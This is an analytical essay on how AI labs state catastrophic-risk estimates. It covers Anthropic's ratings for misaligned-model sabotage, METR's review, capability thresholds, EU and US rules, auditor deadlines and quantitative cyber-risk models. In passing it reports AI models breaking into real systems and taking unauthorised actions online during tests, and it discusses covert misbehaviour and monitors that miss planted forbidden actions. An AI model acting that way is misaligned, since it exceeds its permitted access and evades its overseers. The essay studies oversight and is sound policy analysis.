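Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, notes that the Trust had not used this power and urges it to do so next time. The policy requires an outside review only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that an outside safety researcher could not judge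 the conclusions.

### How "very low" became "low"

At least five times in a year, Anthropic has rated the danger of a model sabotaging or deceiving its operators. The category's name has changed from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", but the ratings form a series.

| Date | Rating | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Trial run of the format |
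| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" | First report under the new policy |
| April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | The company thought the risk had risen |
| June 2026 | "low", corrected to "very low" | Mistake in a summary |
| August 2026 | "low" | The company had become less certain |

The first rating appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which named its four writers and two internal reviewers, so readers knew whose judgement it was. The April rating accompanied a new model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged riskier than its predecessors. Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its precautions to keep risks low, but it kept the rating at "very low".

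In August, by contrast, the report's argument still led to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it trusted the argument less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document released with its September models, likewise says that the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after recent incidents. Someone who compared only the ratings would have concluded that the risk was steady in the spring and rose in the summer.

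Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents that were not catastrophic but gave the company reason to doubt how well it understood its models. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, because an outside contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

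In June, the summary of a system card rated the risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Someone who read only the summary had little way to notice the mistake, because either rating would have looked plausible. Seven weeks after the correction, the company adopted "low" as its rating.

Raising a rating because of uncertainty is reasonable. Suppose the company argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900. If the incidents raise the chance of an unsound argument to 1 in 20, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 200, even though the argument is unchanged. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommended this correction for very small calculated risks.

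"Low" could now mean two things, and a board would respond differently to each. If good evidence puts the risk at 1 in 200, the company needs stronger safeguards. If the evidence suggests 1 in 10,000 but might be badly wrong, the first priority is to find out, perhaps by paying for more tests or an outside review. The February report had a phrase for the second situation, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which Anthropic applied to novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have used the same phrase for misalignment in August.

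It is also unclear what Anthropic has committed to do under a "very low" or a "low" rating. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly after raising the rating. That may have been the right decision, but it means readers cannot tell from the company's behaviour how much worse "low" is than "very low".

### How the press reported the change

The Axios headline began "Anthropic sees AI risks rising". The story said the risks were "still low — but not as low" as in the previous report, and attributed the change to the incidents. This was a fair summary of the change in rating, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company's estimate of the danger had gone up. A story carried by the trading platform Webull distinguished the rating from the estimate, reporting that the company's arguments would probably still have supported "very low".

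Other outlets changed what the rating was about. It concerns catastrophic harm from misaligned models, the first danger the report discusses. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) divided the report's subject matter into catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, and "smaller hazards". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated this division and applied the new rating to the smaller hazards. Its readers would have thought that a minor risk had gone from "very low" to "low", and would have had good reason to ignore it.

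The OECD runs a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. According to one of them, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic was withholding an internal model called Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. The summary took two facts from the same report, a higher rating and an unreleased model, and presented the first as the cause of the second.

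The focus on one word also drew attention away from the rest of the 186-page document. The rating for automated research had also risen from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but fewer people noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on weapons, which said that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Reporters had to read to the fourth section to find this, while a change of rating is easy to put in a headline.

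### Words without a scale

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says the risk reports "quantify risk", but the February summary uses words, with no table linking them to numbers. Mowshowitz goes through the August report's definitions one by one. They cover terms such as "misalignment", "pervasive" and "severe", but he mentions none for "low" or "likely". The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't provide a scale either.

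The company defines some of its terms with numbers. Its threshold for automated research refers to models that could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost. A footnote in the February report defines a "very large increase" in the chance of a later catastrophe as a relative increase of at least 50%. For example, if that chance were 2%, successful sabotage would raise it to 3% or higher. The company therefore quantifies how severe the harm would be, but not how likely it is.

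It is unclear whether "low" means a higher risk than "very low" or includes it. In August, "low" meant a higher risk. The February table rates three dangers "very low" and one "low", but the sentence after it concludes that risks are "low" for all four. There, "low" evidently includes "very low", as "likely" includes "very likely" on the climate panel's scale.

Mowshowitz found a related problem in the August argument. The report divides the total risk into parts and rates one of them, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment (such as a planted backdoor), as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words have fixed meanings, the claims never supported "very low", and the company's extra caution only raised the rating to the level the claims already implied. More likely, different sections used "low" loosely, but nobody can check that without a scale.

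Undefined words cause the most problems when an argument has several steps. In its August report, Anthropic says it would be "likely" to prevent most catastrophic harm from a misaligned model working inside the company. Its argument is that the model would have to try repeatedly, some attempts would happen where the company could see them, and staff would notice at least one and stop the model.

Suppose each of those four steps is "likely" given the steps before it, and "likely" means 55% to 80%, as it does for US intelligence agencies. This range is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic.

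| Meaning of "likely" | One step | Two steps | Three steps | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 55% | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| Top of the range | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

The conclusion has a probability between 9% and 41%, which is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on the same scale, even though every step was likely. For the conclusion to be likely too, each step would need a probability of at least 86%. Anthropic's staff may well think that some of the steps are nearly certain, and harm might fail to happen for reasons outside the chain. But a reader who sees only the word can't tell whether each step has a probability of 60%, which would make the conclusion 13% probable, or 95%, which would make it 81% probable.

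Words can also understate an argument, because separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion strengthen one another. The August report rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe and widespread misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It rates two of the four supporting claims "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". In principle, the overall rating can be stronger than the ratings of the claims that support it. If someone starts out thinking that misalignment is as likely as not, and finds four separate pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if the model is sound as if it is misaligned, the first piece lowers the chance of misalignment to 25% and all four lower it to about 1%.

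That calculation assumes that the four pieces are independent. According to Mowshowitz, the company's first claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence, and the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. On the intelligence scale, "unlikely" starts at 20%. If there is a 20% chance that the first claim is wrong, and a misaligned model would then look as good as a sound one on all four counts, the chance of misalignment is about 17% instead of 1%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the first claim deserves more of a director's attention than the other four together.

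### METR's review of the February report

In March 2026, METR's staff began reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded there that the risk of catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, or by a weaker model was very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

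Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show differences between good models, so the "very low" verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even 16 carefully considered answers of this kind can't support "very low".

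Five of the sixteen respondents gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic did not follow up with the other eleven in the same way. If two of them had also misread the question, in a way that made the model look weaker, nobody would have found out. Checking only the unwelcome answers biases the result even if every correction is right. The same would have been true at JPMorgan if traders had looked for flaws only in estimates that were too high.

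The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title referred to the safety level the answers might trigger, and its main table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 less capable than the threshold required, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. The company and its reviewer therefore agreed on the rating for different reasons. If the board had asked METR only whether it agreed with "very low", METR would have said yes, and the directors would not have heard about the survey.

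According to METR, Anthropic responded by planning a correction. The report had claimed that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but the company told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected the company to make this clear and dropped the complaint from an updated version of its review. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. Changing the answer options would take little extra effort, since employees must already think of a probability to know which side of 50% they are on.

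METR also used one-word verdicts, but defined them by how much an issue affected the report's main conclusion. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a "significant" one added meaningful uncertainty without overturning it, and a "critical" one would probably have led METR to disagree with it. With these definitions, readers know what each word implies without a number.

### Yes-or-no thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

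OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their policies on capability thresholds instead of overall ratings. Each lab describes a dangerous ability in advance, then decides whether each new model has it. If a model does, the lab must add safeguards or hold the model back.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for each kind of danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal staff group advises on whether a model has reached a threshold, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions.

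Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, with an earlier alert threshold so that staff have time to prepare. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. An evaluation can therefore have three results instead of two, and the middle one means that a model may soon reach the critical level.

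When the evidence is unclear, labs have sometimes treated a model as though it had crossed a capability threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical capability in cybersecurity.

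This practice is the best argument for thresholds. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent all the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them would do $1 billion of damage on average. The safeguards are then worth their cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A lab whose experts put that chance anywhere between 5% and 60% can act at once, without settling on a single figure it can't defend. Anyone who wants to release the model without the safeguards bears the burden of proof.

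The resulting label is harder to interpret. "High" might mean that testers watched the model do something dangerous, or that they could not design a test to rule it out. OpenAI explained which it meant for ChatGPT agent, but people who repeat the label may leave out the explanation. A government deciding how urgently to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would want to know which meaning applies.

Labs that are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold do not always treat it as crossed. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It released the model for general use with the same biological safeguards as the previous one. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden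 jump in ability in advance. If a policy does not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable, two labs with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions.

Anthropic partly avoided this problem with its threshold for automated research. By February 2026, confidently ruling out that threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published the sabotage risk report that would have been required if it had. The verdict then mattered less, because readers got the supporting argument either way.

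### When labs rewrite their thresholds

A threshold restrains a lab only if the lab can't move it when a model gets close. Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to be cautious about a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made good release decisions so far. On this view, thresholds are serious statements of intent but poor predictors of what a lab will do in a borderline case.

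Anthropic's own changelog supplies plenty of material for the objection.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards, only more testing |
| May 2025 | The security standard for dangerous models no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
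| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons requires a model to substitute for scarce human experts |
| July 2026 | The research threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first released a model under that standard. The Next Web highlights a change made a year later, which replaced a threshold of being able to "significantly help" with novel weapons with one of being able to "functionally substitute" for rare experts. A model that halved the time an existing team needs could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz accepts that the new wording describes the main danger but worries that it leaves out others.

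The July 2026 revision is the hardest to follow. If AI tools doubled the pace of AI research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would be unchanged, and under the revised policy the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. This reasoning is coherent, but if the shortage ended, progress would double with no change in the models. The revision took effect a week before the cutoff date for the August report's assessment of the company's models.

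None of this shows that Anthropic changed a threshold to let a particular model pass. The company publishes each change with its reasons, the board has to approve it, and some changes have added obligations, such as the Trust's power to demand a review. The early thresholds were also guesses about technology that didn't exist yet. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and holding a company to a badly worded rule would not make anyone safer. Mowshowitz also accepts that companies need to be able to relax their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones.

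OpenAI has also rewritten its rules. Its first framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in each risk category. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels, stopped tracking persuasion as a category, and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

The timing of a change to a threshold matters more than whether the change makes it stricter or looser. A lab that rewrites a threshold while assessing a model could, for one round, publish its result under both the old and new wording. If the results match, the lab has shown, with little extra work, that the new wording didn't affect the outcome. If they differ, the board knows that the new wording changed the result and can ask whether it would have approved the change had no model been waiting for release.

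### Evidence of pressure from executives and boards

There is little direct evidence that executives or directors shape these verdicts. The obvious case to examine is the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He left after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

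Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems improve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. In the passages the two outlets report, Robinson doesn't accuse anyone of asking him to change a rating or a threshold verdict. A shortage of time could still affect the verdicts, because staff who must finish before a launch date will run fewer tests and have less chance to dispute a result. This is an inference from his account of one company.

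More is known about how AI labs structure their approval process than about how people behave within it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who want to release a model also have the last word on its assessment, unless the board steps in. At JPMorgan, the people who needed a lower number pressured the people checking it, and Senate investigators were able to read the emails. Nobody has published comparable records from an AI lab, so the lack of evidence of similar pressure there is weak reassurance.

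Anthropic chose to question only the five employees whose survey answers implied more risk. That decision is the closest thing to a documented influence on a verdict, and METR does not attribute it to an executive. The company also had the right to veto both of METR's reviews, but it did not use the veto or remove any passages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their comments on the August rating only on the company's internal report, and that the changes they made after hearing from Anthropic did not alter their conclusions. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

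## What AI laws and codes ask labs to report

Four texts contain the main rules on what frontier labs should do or report in the European Union and the United States. None of them requires a single probability of catastrophe, and they allow Anthropic to call a risk "low" without defining the word. They do ask for yes-or-no decisions and short summaries, which can hide uncertainty as well as a single number can.

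| Text | Status in December 2026 | Form of the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Words, scores, ranges or distributions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The lab's choice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The lab's choice |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None specified |

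The exact figures in these rules mostly determine who has to report. The EU chapter applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can count their operations and revenue, so these figures work much better as hard thresholds than the probability of a catastrophe does.

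### The EU Code's estimates, tiers and margins

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. Independent experts prepared the Code, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A lab that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

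The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Labs that sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples include a one-word score ("moderate" or "critical") and a pair of words ("probability: unlikely" with "impact: high"). Its only numerical example is a pair of ranges, one for the probability and one for the damage in euros. The Code therefore allows a lab to submit a lower and an upper bound, as Lohn recommends.

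A lab could also submit "unlikely" with no scale, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports, would have to ask what the word meant. But the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, so if quantitative methods become standard, the AI Office could decide that "moderate" on its own doesn't meet that requirement.

The Code's most explicit provisions for uncertainty concern dates. A lab must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and the lab has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample company framework, based mainly on the Code, with a separate heading for these timelines. Readers would be less likely to mistake a forecast in this form for a single-year prediction than they were with the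 title "AI 2027".

Each lab defines its own tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, similar to the capability thresholds labs already use. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though a lab may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The Code requires labs to use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, a lab may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

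The lab must then apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been.

Suppose a lab sets a tier at 50% success on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 42%. With earlier models, outside testers later got scores up to 12 points higher than the lab's own. If the lab uses a 12-point margin, it has to treat the new model as scoring 54%, which reaches the tier, but with a 5-point margin the model would count as scoring 47% and stay below it. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so the lab's choice could decide whether the model reaches the tier.

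Under the Code, a lab may go ahead only if it judges each systemic risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This step discards the most detail about uncertainty, because the decision has only two outcomes. The Code also requires labs to judge the overall risk but gives no method for combining, say, a small chance of a pandemic with a large chance of costly cyberattacks.

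The AI Office sees much of what is missing from the verdict. Before releasing a model, the lab must normally give the office a report that justifies the decision and explains the safety margin. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the lab's leading model changes, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

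The public gets much less than the AI Office. Labs publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it has to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results. A lab could send the AI Office a range from 0.1% to 10% and tell the public that the risk is acceptable. Publishing a probability range would rarely help attackers or competitors, though some of the other missing detail could.

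The Code also offers some protection against pressure on the estimates. A lab can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of risk assessment. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the man who built the new risk model worked for a trader. But the lab's executive would still compare the risk with criteria that the lab wrote itself.

### Summaries in California and New York

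Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 53 the first US law on frontier AI safety.

California's *SB 53* gives large developers three main reporting duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, and they are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

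The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its likelihood, so one developer might consider a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an incident material and another might not. Anthropic's risk reports also define the harm with numbers but describe its likelihood in words.

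SB 53 allows a lab to summarise a hundred-page explanation of its uncertainty in one paragraph, and doesn't require that paragraph to include a range or a level of confidence. Uncertainty can therefore be lost in the summary, even though the law doesn't require developers to make a yes-or-no finding that a risk is acceptable.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That should discourage a lab from calling a risk "low" when its own staff think otherwise. But it may also encourage vague wording, because a prosecutor could more easily show that "1 in 10,000" contradicts a lab's internal estimates than that "low" does. A lab that published its full range of estimates would reduce this legal risk.

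The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would have required a yes-or-no judgement on every release without defining how much risk was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. The incident reports could eventually be more useful than the summaries for checking risk estimates, because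 they record actual events.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

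The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to several in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company should have in place | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A staff team that checks the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
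| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could hold its first review without an auditor's findings, and a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit.

Neither the accord nor the published deadlines specify a format for the auditors' reports or require a probability of catastrophe. The auditor has to judge whether the controls work, and a "yes" could leave out a lot, even with good evidence. Suppose the auditor plants 100 forbidden actions and the company's monitor catches 96. The best estimate is that the monitor misses 4%, but with only 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. If a model attempted 10,000 such actions a year, the monitor would miss between about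 100 and 1,000 of them. A board told only that the controls were "operating effectively" would not learn that range.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings. Her warning about scope is sound, though her company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors.

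Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The board committee could use that freedom well by asking for error rates, ranges and a list of what the auditor did not test, though the accord does not require it to.

### Whether governments should set numerical limits

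None of the four texts sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, whereas US nuclear safety goals set one for deaths near power plants. Supporters of numerical limits for AI want one standard for every lab. Under the EU Code, two labs can accept different levels of risk to the same public, and under SB 53 outsiders may never learn what level a lab accepts.

A numerical limit would also let a government control the total risk from all labs. If it would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and ten labs were building frontier models, it could allow each lab about 1 in 10,000. It can't divide a capability threshold among labs this way, and ten risks that are each rated "low" may add up to a total that is too high to be rated "low".

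A limit on risk might also last longer than a limit on capabilities. Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds several times as its models changed, but the risk the public will accept shouldn't change just because a new model performs better on a test.

Critics answer that the estimates are too weak to support an enforceable limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the regulator's experts might put a lab's risk at 1 in 2,000 and the lab's experts might put it at 1 in 50,000. With no past catastrophes to settle the disagreement, a court would have to decide which experts were more convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on extinction probabilities is stronger here, because a limit would make the probability decisive.

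A limit would also give labs a reason to produce low estimates, as JPMorgan's limit did for its traders. Unlike the traders, labs have no daily results to check those estimates against.

Supporters of single-number estimates can reply that capability thresholds depend on the same uncertain judgements. A lab that chooses a threshold has decided, at least roughly, that models below it are safe enough, and leaving out the number doesn't make that decision more reliable. This is a good reason to write down the estimate behind a threshold, but a weaker reason to enforce that estimate, because a regulator can at least observe whether a model passes a test.

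### Using a risk limit to choose a capability threshold

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that a company define the risk it would accept, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides about a model. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code.

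In a hypothetical example, a government decides that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts think each group attempting an attack without AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but they don't know how many groups try.

| Groups trying each year | Yearly chance of an attack without AI | Maximum with AI | How far AI could raise each group's chance |
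|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.12% | sixfold |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.3% | by half |
| 2,000 | 2% | 2.1% | by 5% |

The government could take the middle row and set the threshold at a model that raises a novice's chance of success by half. Labs would then test whether people who have the model do that much better on relevant laboratory tasks than people who don't. Nobody would need to recalculate the yearly chance of an attack for each release, and people would argue about the number of groups before any particular model was waiting for approval.

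The proposal's weakness is that the choice of threshold still depends heavily on a number nobody knows. In the example, the same risk limit supports thresholds from a 5% improvement to a sixfold one. A cautious government would prefer the 5% threshold in the bottom row, but a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not reliably detect so small an improvement. Laboratory tasks are also only a rough substitute for a real attack.

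Even so, the compromise uses the weak estimates for a purpose they suit better. If the estimated number of groups were wrong, the threshold would be too strict or too lax, but a government could correct it for every lab at once when it learned more. An error in the estimate of a single lab's total risk could lead to a model being wrongly approved, and no one might ever notice.

The EU Code's tiers describe capabilities but may also incorporate risk estimates, and the Code leaves both to the labs. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, and would give risk limits a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. A regulator that set a risk limit now could publish the range of assumptions behind each capability threshold, so that a lab or a critic could challenge the most important one.

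## AI risk assessments that state their uncertainty

A government would have to estimate how many groups attempt attacks and how often they succeed to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. SaferAI, a research organisation, has built models that estimate both for AI-assisted cyberattacks and give a range around each estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Its method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

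### From scenario steps to a distribution

For each kind of attack, analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success causes. They multiply the four to get the expected yearly damage, which is the average over many years under the same conditions.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so experts estimate the chance of each step given that the one before it worked. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole attack has a 33% chance. If AI raised the chance of each step to 90%, the chance of the whole attack would nearly double, to 59%.

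The analysts first estimate these quantities for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then look at tasks from two hacking tests for AI models and judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss one another's answers and estimate again.

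A computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then draws a random value for every quantity and multiplies the values together. Repeating the draw and multiplication many times is called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about several quantities, those pessimistic estimates are multiplied together.

In an invented example, there are 5, 10 or 30 criminal groups, and each group makes 100, 200 or 600 attempts a year. All nine combinations are equally likely. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million.

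| Summary of the nine results | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|
| Middle value of each input, multiplied | $20 million |
| Median | $30 million |
| Mean | $45 million |
| One chance in three | $60 million or more |
| One chance in nine | $180 million |

Multiplying the middle values gives less than half the mean, because it ignores the combinations in which both inputs are high.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers build such models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. It calls for uncertainty to be reported explicitly, but the comparison would still turn a distribution into a yes or no. With a limit of $50 million, the median and the mean in the example both pass, despite a one-in-three chance that the expected damage is over the limit. A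 regulator could avoid this by writing the required confidence into the limit. If it required 95% confidence that the expected damage was below $50 million, the example would fail, because the confidence is only 67%.

### What SaferAI's models found

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware to lock the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand payment. The starting estimates, without AI, had these ranges.

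| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

Multiplying the two most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the low values give 75 and the high values give 20,000. The simulation's 90% range is narrower than 75 to 20,000 because few runs put both quantities at the same extreme.

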